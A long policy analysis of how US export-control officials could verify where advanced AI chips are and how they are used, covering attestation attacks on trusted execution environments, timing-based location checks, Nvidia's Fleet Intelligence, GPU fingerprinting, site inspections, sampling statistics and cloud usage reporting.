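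- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, broke the assumption that an Intel processor's attestation key stays secret, which eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* says requires physical access or a place in the supply chain, and Intel called it out of scope.
- *TEE.fail*, led by the same two universities, extracted attestation keys from newer, fully updated machines with physical access and under $1,000 of equipment, and Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remained out of scope.

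According to Keysight, the equipment for the first two attacks costs between $50 and $1,000. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that no software or firmware update can fix the Battering RAM weakness, and that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. That advice is sensible for a cloud company, but it doesn't help an official who suspects the customer of being the attacker.

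The TEE.fail team told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could read a user's data and return false results "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process". AMD again planned no mitigation. There was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these were likely to be expensive.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the stolen keys let attackers run AI workloads without TEE protection while Nvidia's confidential computing appeared to be working. The keys came from the Intel or AMD processor that shares a server with the GPUs. Nvidia's confidential mode needs such a processor and relies on its maker to protect the customer's data in the server's main memory. So customers depend on the competence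 of Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia wants to stop devices attached to a server's memory and data connections from leaking data, and they class this as protection against *basic* physical attacks. TEE.fail uses a device of that kind. Nvidia depends on two other companies to meet part of this goal, and both have declared the attack out of scope.

TEE.fail seriously weakens the claim that a particular workload ran inside a protected environment, which a usage report for export controls might depend on. It does much less to weaken the claim that a particular GPU answered a challenge, because that claim depends on the GPU's own device key, and the keys in the published results belonged to other companies' processors.

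That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia's device keys are safe. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract them. They propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks. They expect such checks to need better-protected chips than those on sale at the time.

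### What a sound attestation leaves open

If every link held, BIS would know that a GPU on its list had started with a particular version of Nvidia's firmware and was working when the challenge arrived. It would not know where the GPU was, who was using it or for what. The standard measurements cover the driver and the start-up firmware but not the customer's own program, although Flashbots notes that attested firmware can attest to software running on top of it.

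As soon as the check ends, the holder can also restart the chip with different signed firmware or turn off the confidential mode. To detect either change, a relying party would have to repeat its challenge at times the holder can't predict.

A missing response is harder to interpret than a failed signature. Suppose a site has 1,000 licensed GPUs and 1% are out of service on any given day (an invented figure). Ten chips would then fail to respond, and a smuggler who took ten could hide the theft among the normal breakdowns for a while. However, a chip sent for repair should eventually come back, and a dead one should still exist. BIS could therefore require the holder of any chip that has not responded for 30 days to get it responding or show it to an inspector. The holder's cooperation would provide evidence that the cryptography can't provide by itself.

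### Whether a breakable check is worth having

Baker and colleagues expect technical checks of this sort, including those built into chips, to be possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure progress substantially. There is still a decent case for using them against smugglers now.

A smuggler can divert unchecked chips with little more than a truck and false paperwork. If the chips must answer checks, the smuggler also has to keep correct replies coming from the expected location after the chips have gone. That requires copied keys, a class break or help from inside the vendor. A smuggler who has none of these will stop replying and attract attention.

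The seventh step, matching each reply to the licence list, makes copying much harder to scale. In the cloud, a thief with one genuine key may be able to pass off many machines as genuine, because customers check only whether a machine is real. But a smuggler who removes 10,000 listed GPUs needs 10,000 different keys, unless the verifier fails to check which chip sent each reply, in which case one stolen key is enough.

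Flashbots has a simple test for whether this is enough. It considers a system insecure if the reward for an attack approaches or exceeds its cost. Suppose that 10,000 GPUs cost $300 million to $400 million, as at the prices assumed earlier, and that each one fetches an extra $10,000 in China. The extra $10,000 and the prices of a key below are invented:

| Cost of copying one key | Cost for 10,000 GPUs | Share of purchase price | Smuggler's result per GPU |
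|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 million | About 3% | $9,000 profit |
| $20,000 | $200 million | 50–67% | $10,000 loss |

At the lower price, copying a key is a minor business expense for a smuggler. The higher price would deter a commercial smuggler, but a government that badly wanted the chips might still pay it. The case for imperfect attestation is therefore fairly good against smugglers if keys are expensive to copy, but poor against states at either price.

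The $1,000 for TEE.fail covered reusable equipment but not skilled labour, and the equipment extracted keys from a different kind of chip, so the figure doesn't settle which row is closer to the truth. Before relying on attestation, BIS should pay independent laboratories to find out what it costs to extract a GPU's own key. Flashbots also suggests improving such estimates by offering a bounty that rises slowly over time. If nobody claims it at $5,000 or $50,000, that is some evidence that an attack costs more, though a thief who could earn more by smuggling would have little reason to claim it.

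A breakable check could also do harm if BIS stopped visiting sites whose chips passed it, because a smuggler with copied keys would then be safer than under the old system. A few visits would change that. If 100 of a site's 1,000 GPUs were gone but copies of their keys still passed the check, an inspector who asked to see 30 GPUs picked at random from the licence would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was missing. To fool her, the smuggler would need convincing dummies in the racks as well as copied keys.

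## Judging a location report

BIS can use a sound attestation to confirm that a listed chip is working, but not to determine where it is. The timing method also measures how long the same exchange takes.

### What a reply time proves

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

*maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)*

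If a chip answers a server in Singapore in 12 milliseconds over glass fibre, it is within about 1,200 kilometres of the server. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,200 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. A faster link, such as radio, might carry the signal part of the way, but even at the full speed of light the limit would be 1,800 kilometres, which still excludes mainland China.

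A 1,200-kilometre circle around Singapore includes Jakarta, Phnom Penh, Ho Chi Minh City and all of peninsular Malaysia. The reply therefore supports the claim "not in mainland China" much better than the claim "in Malaysia". Replies to more servers shrink the area. If the same chip answered a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds, it would be within 200 kilometres of that city, an area that contains little except Malaysia, the sea and a strip of Sumatra.

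The formula treats the whole delay as travel time, and some of it never is. Take a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, with these invented delays:

- 4.5 ms of travel, because the cable route is 450 kilometres long;
- 1.5 ms in routers and switches;
- 4 ms for the chip to produce its signature.

The reply takes 10 milliseconds, so the formula gives a limit of 1,000 kilometres for a chip that is 300 kilometres away. Delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a poor connection. The official can remove some of the delay by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply, though that won't help if the cable route itself is indirect.

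If an official doesn't subtract the signing time, the distance limit is looser but holds however fast the chip becomes. Subtracting a known signing time of 4 milliseconds would tighten the limit to 600 kilometres, but if the holder found a way to sign in 1 millisecond, the chip could be 900 kilometres away and still pass.

On the ordinary internet the limit can be very loose. The LessWrong post *AI compute governance: verifying AI chip location* describes an exercise in which the author timed replies from cloud servers to British Columbia, and for one provider the calculated distance stretched across the Pacific. (The exercise multiplies the full round trip by 200 kilometres, so its distances are twice as large as they should be. It is an easy mistake to make.)

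*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that timing a chip's replies to a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and still precise enough for export controls. Internet addresses are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's advanced B300 GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China, but cautioned that a proxy could produce the same result for hardware elsewhere. If one of those GPUs had sent a signed reply to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds, that would have shown that it was outside China, whatever address it used.

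### How the check can fail

The timing check depends on three conditions it can't test: the reply comes from the right chip, the landmark server is where the official thinks it is and records true times, and the chip is switched on and connected. If someone has stolen the device key, for instance, the check locates the device using the copied key.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe three kinds of evasion. A holder can slow the chip's replies to make the location less precise, or use a faster connection to make a distant chip seem near. An adversary who controls a landmark server can falsify the times. They propose two countermeasures: a central register that ties each chip to a site, and dense networks of landmark servers near the places where diversion is most likely.

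The register helps most against slowed replies. If it places a chip 50 kilometres from a server but the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the delay needs explaining. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that a slowed reply produces a suspiciously wide area, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators can treat as a warning. They should probably ask questions first, since a faulty cable can cause the same delay.

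A dense network of servers helps when a chip might use an unusually fast connection to hide its distance. Suppose an official notices that honest traffic covers only 50 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, and uses that speed to calculate how far away a chip can be. A chip on a direct fibre line could then be twice as far away as the official believes. The official can avoid this error by using the speed of light, which no connection can exceed. This makes the circle of possible locations larger, but if a server is near the site, honest replies arrive so quickly that the circle is still small.

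Extra servers also make it easier to catch one that records false times, because its times will tend to conflict with those from nearby servers. This helps against an outsider who takes over a single server, but it helps much less if one company runs them all, since a dishonest operator or an intruder in the company's central systems could falsify the times on every server.

A chip can't reply while it is packed in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald warn that timing gives little visibility between export and installation, so it would not detect a diversion in transit. BIS could narrow this gap by setting a deadline for each new chip to reply from its registered site. Some lawful data centres also keep their chips off the internet permanently. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to on-site audits as the solution for those sites.

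### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that, according to an Nvidia official, the software would estimate location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

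A year later, Nvidia made the service, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for some customers. The requirement, announced on 30 November 2026, applies to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then. The Malaysian cloud company would presumably have to install it, but the rule as announced would not apply to a foreign bank or university that runs its own chips.

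The figure of 100,000 chips is weak evidence about smuggling, because the customers who installed the software while it was optional had the least to hide. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That implies a higher rate of smuggling than the Financial Times figure did, though the latter was a minimum.

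TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not specify how it would verify location during audits. Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia's technical post *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* describes a small program, called the agent, that runs on the customer's servers and streams readings about the GPUs, the host machine and the network to a cloud service. The readings include power, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is.

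| Part | Who runs it | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the server | The customer | The source code, and samples of the data it sends |
| Cloud service and dashboard | Nvidia | The customer sees its own dashboard; Nvidia presents only the agent and its tools as open source |
| Attestation verifier | Nvidia | The pass or fail result |
| Servers that time the replies | Nvidia, according to its official | The post does not describe them |

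The customer and Nvidia both see the data, and Nvidia also collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults across all its users. Customers can download reports on their chips and the chips' integrity status, and could give those reports to BIS. The post does not mention a direct connection for BIS.

Publishing the agent's code lets the buyer confirm that the program only reads data and changes nothing on the machine. It helps BIS much less, because the suspect in a diversion case controls the machine the agent runs on and could install an altered copy. BIS should therefore rely only on what the chip signs or what someone else's server measures.

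Older chips don't sign their readings. Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On those newer chips, attestation runs daily or on demand. Readings from a Hopper chip could still show BIS what a customer claims to have, but no signature would tie the claim to a particular chip.

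The reliability of a location report also depends heavily on who measures the network delay, and the post does not explain how the service works out location. Its dashboard can group machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud location", which may mean only that the customer typed in an address. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying a report in The Register, describes a bundle of readings, signed by the chip, that includes the network delay. If Nvidia's server measures the delay, the holder can't make it shorter than physics allows. If software on the holder's machine measures it, the holder could change the number before the chip signs it, and the signature would still be genuine.

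### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel would identify a GPU by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips, instead of by a device key. Their program makes the processing blocks inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do it. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint.

If each chip had only one fingerprint, a smuggler could save it and replay it after moving the chip. Tee and Happel therefore start each race from a different number, called a seed, which determines which parts of the chip take part and how long each one waits. Somebody would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before sale. Later, a server would send one unused seed, compare the returned fingerprint with the record and time the reply.

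The test used 24 rented H200s, with each chip run ten times on each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. A test run's closest match in the record came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of test runs identified the right chip every time.

This first result is promising, but the test was small. Even with a perfect score, the margin of error allows for up to 1.5% of identifications to be wrong, which would be 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000. The error rate could also be higher in a fleet that large, because there are more chips to confuse with one another. The task is easier if a verifier only has to confirm that a chip matches its own entry. Tee and Happel say further work must establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

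The timing is a bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a holder who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be 2,900 kilometres farther away than it appeared, which is more than the distance from Singapore to mainland China. To keep this error below 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to be sure that nobody could speed up the run by more than about 0.03%. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might optimise the program or run the chip above its normal speed. For now, the method may help to establish which chip answered, but the delay gives almost no information about where it was.

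Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, registration would take about 100 minutes per chip, which is reasonable for a chip that costs $30,000. The record would need careful protection because it would contain the answers to all future challenges. A thief who copied it could answer for every chip on the list, which would be a class break.

### Sending someone to look

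Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to check the hardware itself instead. They rate on-site inspections, random returns and timing as highly effective, and both kinds of video check as moderately effective.

| Method | Cost and burden | Evidence it gives | What could fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High: travel, skilled staff and access to the building | The machines are there, and work if the inspector tests them | Dummies, false labels, impostors |
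| Fixed cameras | Intrusive to install, cheaper afterwards | A continuous view of the racks | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough | Staff time on both sides, no travel | Whatever the auditor asks to see | Synthetic video, false labels |
| Random return | The owner ships a chip; a US office needs storage and trained staff | The chip itself, in an official's hands | Replicas, or a chip brought back from elsewhere |
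| Timing | Firmware and servers, then little per check | A distance limit for every connected chip | Copied keys, false times |

Even inspectors who visit in person can be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the scheme involved setting out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

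An inspector who counted boxes and read stickers could easily have approved that site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against a list sent in advance, looking for tampered labels, and probing the equipment to confirm that it works. Asking the powered-on chips for an attestation is a slower but stronger check, with the inspector's laptop acting as a landmark server a few metres from the chip. An empty replica couldn't sign anything, so the smuggler would need a copied key and a working computer hidden in the rack to use it.

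Video saves the cost of travel, but the auditor has to trust the footage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors guard against AI-generated footage by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras could sign their footage with their own keys, and each could be placed in view of another camera that would record any tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating containers.

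The IAEA's early reliance on mechanistic inspections of declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A chip inspector can avoid part of this problem by choosing serial numbers from the list of all exported chips, rather than from the chips in the building. The owner then has to produce the chosen chip, wherever it is.

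Under random returns, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the short deadline helps confirm that the chips were already in the country. It helps only a little, because a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Their suggestion that owners use an established courier would probably help more, because the courier's records would show where it collected the parcel.

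They also argue that returns would be only a small burden, citing a study of 1,056 GPUs in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. This is reasonable if the sample is spread thinly across a large fleet. Owners of 100,000 chips would expect to replace about 450 a year, so 60 returns would add about 13%. But a single site with 1,000 chips normally replaces four or five a year, so taking 60 from it would be a serious nuisance, and an inspector's visit would suit it better.

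BIS has few people to send. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this amount would not fully close its resource gap. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

### How many chips to check

An inspector can learn a lot from a small sample. If smugglers have diverted 5% of a fleet, each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being where it should be. The chance that 60 such chips are all in place is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so an inspector who asks for 60 random chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

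| Share of chips diverted | Random chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one missing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the fleet, so sampling takes few checks at the scale that matters most. If exporters had sent a million chips abroad (a round number for illustration), Petrie's threshold of 10,000 would be 1% of them, and 299 random checks would probably reveal the diversion. The same checks would almost certainly miss a smuggler who took 50 chips.

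The calculation requires a complete list to draw from, and BIS doesn't have one. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS's licence and export records show cumulative shipments rather than what is at each site now, and that the ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. The Chip Security Act would leave a register optional, so the cheapest form of inspection may depend on a provision that the Commerce Department could choose not to use.

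The inspector also has to recognise when a chip is missing. If dummies fooled her half the time, she would need to check 119 chips instead of 59 to have the same chance of detecting 5% diversion. A small sample is also more useful for detecting diversion than for estimating its extent. Three missing chips out of 60 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

### Whether timing is feasible and worth the money

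The semiconductor industry has resisted making any of this compulsory. In July 2025, groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they wanted a comprehensive review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated, and warned that the cost could be too great.

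Supporters replied that timing uses features the chips already have. The CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes on Nvidia chips, and Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has run successfully on the H100. By the end of 2026, Nvidia's own product had made this reply much stronger. Nvidia requires its customers to prove where their chips are, so it can hardly argue that the software to do this can't be built.

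Software that works for honest customers may still be easy to fool, and outsiders can't judge that until Nvidia explains how it will check location in audits. Buyers also have to trust new software that sends data out of the building. The CAIS Action Fund is too quick to reassure them when it argues that a software update would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, which may be true but doesn't address the risk from the software itself.

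The objection about cost looks weaker. IAPS put the cost of setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years at under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same 2024 report for much higher figures, with under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the highest server cost, spread over 100,000 chips, comes to $125 per chip per year, which is less than half a percent of the purchase price.

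Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, compared timing with physical inspections and found timing more cost-effective. They concluded that a timing system combined with a small number of inspections would probably be best. Their analysis accompanies *Tracking AI Chips*, a longer report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

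A rough calculation makes the finding plausible. If a site visit cost $10,000 (an invented figure), $12.5 million would pay for 1,250 visits a year. The same money would run servers that could check every connected chip daily. But the daily checks would not detect a smuggler who had working copies of the device keys, so BIS would have to rely entirely on visits to do so. The number of visits BIS needs therefore depends on how hard the timing system is to fool.

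BIS could test Fleet Intelligence's location reports with a fairly cheap experiment. It could place a few dozen chips at sites Nvidia doesn't know about, let an independent laboratory try to disguise the location of half of them, and count how many Fleet Intelligence puts in the right country.

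## Judging a usage report

Location checks can't show who is renting a chip over the internet, and for years the law hardly required anyone to find out. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the customer. That changed on 19 November 2026, when an interim rule against such rentals took effect.

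Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they have reason to know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this limit to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes. An official may therefore need to know what chips are doing years after their sale.

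### Three levels of report

A usage report can contain three kinds of information. Health and activity data describe the machine's power, temperature and load. Metered amounts give the number of arithmetic operations the chips performed. Workload claims describe what those operations were for, such as training a particular model.

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale that runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The usage mechanisms fit the three levels roughly as follows:

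| | Health and activity data | Metered amounts | Workload claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the number | Sensors on the chip, or the building's electricity meter | Counters on the chip, or a calculation from billing records | A classifier's estimate, the developer's logs, or a protected area of the chip |
| Who could alter it | Whoever controls the server or meter; the vendor, through firmware | Whoever controls the firmware; for billing records, the cloud company | The developer, by disguising the work or editing its logs; the vendor, for a protected area |
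| Ansari's rating | Deployable for coarse detection | Billing records deployable; on-chip meters require R&D | Classification deployable with cooperative users; proofs require R&D |

Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, a steady 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can look much the same on a power meter, so activity data mainly show that someone is running many chips hard.

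The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to build a meter, but also the most vulnerable to cheating, because engineers built them for debugging and left them accessible through the firmware.

A stronger meter needs new hardware. Petrie's licensing circuits could serve as one, since each would reduce an allowance as the chip worked. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit is enough once designers add protection against power analysis and voltage attacks. Doubling the size of the circuits would still use only 1% of the chip's transistors, so time looks like the bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four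 years for wide deployment. By that estimate, if work began in January 2027, such meters would be common between mid-2032 and 2035.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

*10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations*

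If all of this went into training one model, the total would slightly exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain number in the calculation. Avellar and Grunewald, who give the same formula for cloud companies, would let a company that can't measure utilisation assume a default value or infer it from power use. At 30% the total would be 7.8 × 10^24, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10^25, so the same billing records could put a customer on either side of the European threshold.

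A total is also the wrong quantity for the November rule, which limits how much computing power a data centre provides. A customer who rents 750 chips for 30 days and one who rents 7,500 chips for three days both use 540,000 chip-hours in a month, but the second has about ten times the permitted capacity. BIS would need to see the largest number of chips provided at any one time, whereas enforcing a treaty that capped the computing used for each model would require the total.

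### The chips that don't report

Now suppose the operator leaves 2,000 of the 10,000 chips out of the report. The other 8,000 report accurate counts with valid signatures, but their total is 8.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a fifth below the true figure and under the European threshold. Making the device keys harder to steal wouldn't help, because the operator can leave chips out without stealing a key.

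A usage report can be authentic, meaning that the right chips produced its messages and nobody altered them, but still leave out chips that did relevant work. A signature covers only the message it accompanies, so the report's completeness is a separate trust assumption.

Baker and colleagues build their treaty framework around this distinction. An inspector has to check that declared chip uses are as described, and separately rule out undeclared uses in known and hidden data centres.

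In a known data centre, the verifier can ask about any chip on the licence list that hasn't reported. A chip that temporarily stops reporting is easier to catch if it reports its lifetime total rather than its weekly work. If it skips a week, its next total will include that week's operations, provided that nobody can turn the counter back. O'Gara and colleagues include such counters among the components they consider for self-reporting mechanisms.

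An inspector can check a usage report against electricity use, which doesn't rely on the chips to report on themselves. If each chip drew 700 watts, an owner who had 10,000 chips but reported 8,000 would use 7 megawatts instead of the expected 5.6. The owner might blame the extra 1.4 megawatts on cooling, but that would be hard to justify if the inspector had earlier readings from the same building. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing those figures could help expose missing chips, though a bill from the electricity company would be better evidence than the data centre's own statement.

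None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can detect some by their heat, but a smaller or more scattered collection of chips would presumably be harder to spot.

### What the work was for

Even a complete count of operations doesn't show what a chip was used for, because a counter treats operations in a climate simulation and a language model the same way. A low count isn't necessarily reassuring either. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

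The purpose of computing already matters under the November rule. Holland & Knight describe an exemption for computing used exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, if someone submits an online report. An operation counter couldn't distinguish such a system from a chatbot, so the exemption depends largely on what people write in that report.

Workload classification is an attempt to infer the type of work from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory traffic. In research that Ansari cites, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That is a good result for cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a job is spread across several cloud companies. Detecting training also doesn't show whether the exemption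 applies, since recommender systems need training too.

False alarms are a problem here too. If 2% of customers were doing undeclared training, and the classifier missed 5% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 28% of its alarms would be real.

Re-running part of the work gives much stronger evidence. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used in each interval. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the earlier copy and checks whether the result matches the later copy.

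As with missing chips, a small sample can be enough. If a developer had faked 5% of 10,000 intervals, re-running 59 chosen at random would probably catch at least one fake. Those re-runs would take about 0.6% of the original computing, and in the example above, 1,000 of the same chips could finish them in less than two days. So the amount of computing needed isn't the main difficulty.

The harder problem is a developer who prepares for the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. They also discuss how a model can give slightly different outputs when run twice, which makes it harder to tell an honest mismatch from a fake. Ansari rates the whole approach as requiring R&D.

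Re-running also can't reveal the 2,000 missing chips, because the inspector picks only from the work the developer declared. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine re-running with a check that the declared work adds up to the total computing estimated from power meters. An inspector who only re-ran work could accept a false total, while one who only checked the total could accept a false explanation of it.

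### What a customer gives away

Re-running is the most informative check but also the most intrusive, because the customer must put its model and training data on a computer that the inspector trusts. Even activity data can be commercially sensitive. If 10,000 chips run at full load for two months and then go idle, a competitor could guess that a new model is nearly ready.

The cloud company learns little from such data, because it already records chip-hours, power and network traffic to bill its customers. The vendor may learn more, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designers have a commercial interest in seeing how people use their products. Some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, and monitoring would help Nvidia keep its markets separate. A buyer might reasonably worry that the vendor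 would also use data collected for export control to set the price of the buyer's next order.

A government that can order vendors or cloud companies to hand over these records would have the widest view, since it could compare the activity of competing companies in many countries. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

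The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body for 80 companies (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*), opposes workload reporting partly for this reason. Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that even alluding to a duty to report on the tasks running on American chips would worsen foreign buyers' privacy fears. He added that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". Flynn made this argument shortly before the House committee approved the bill in March 2026. He wanted Congress to give BIS more money and staff instead.

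The bill called only for a study of "workload verification methods", but ITI had some reason to expect more. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original version also gave the Secretary of Commerce authority to monitor how people use chips after export.

Flynn's evidence about buyers is weaker. He mentions countries that are replacing American software or have banned their governments from using some of it. This suggests general distrust of American technology but doesn't show how much a study would add to that distrust. ITI had also taken a different position on location verification, supporting a study in a letter to Congress to find out whether it was the most effective approach (ITI, 2025). The same reasoning would favour a study of workload verification.

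ITI's members disagree about the Act as a whole. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 after ITI asked Congress to remove the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the defence bill. Anthropic's departure is not evidence that it would accept workload reports, because the June text had already dropped them. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support export controls, since it competes with Chinese developers.

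Supporters of workload verification reply that an inspector could receive a proof instead of the underlying data. O'Gara and colleagues envisage chips that could report how much computing a training run used, or let an auditor test a model, without giving anyone direct access to the model. Like Baker and colleagues, they also argue that companies could sell more chips if governments could check how buyers used them, because there would be less need for sweeping bans. This responds to ITI's worry about lost sales, though O'Gara and colleagues concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing any controls.

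The technology for such proofs isn't ready. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else, are the obvious candidate, but earlier research that Ansari cites found them too inefficient for large training runs. That research proposed a neutral cluster trusted by both sides, which somebody would have to build and guard. A proof from a protected area of the chip wouldn't reassure a buyer who distrusts the vendor. Sealed monitoring devices that both sides have inspected might reassure that buyer, but they also need more development. ITI therefore has a good case against requiring workload reports in the next few years, though this doesn't give it much reason to oppose studying them.

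### Auditing the cloud companies

BIS could start sooner by using the cloud companies' own records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each company calculate how much computing it has provided to each customer, check the figure against the hours it billed, and report twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. They rate the method as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting it to large customers in high-risk countries.

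The main advantage of these records is that they name the customer. The November rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and a counter on a chip has no information about who is renting it. An approximate count with the customer's name is therefore more useful to BIS than an exact count without it. The records also cover chips already in use, and they needn't reveal anything about the customer's model.

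Some of this information should soon be available anyway. Exporters must now obtain details of a data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre doesn't supply them, the exporter is presumed to know that it needs a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres already serving the restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

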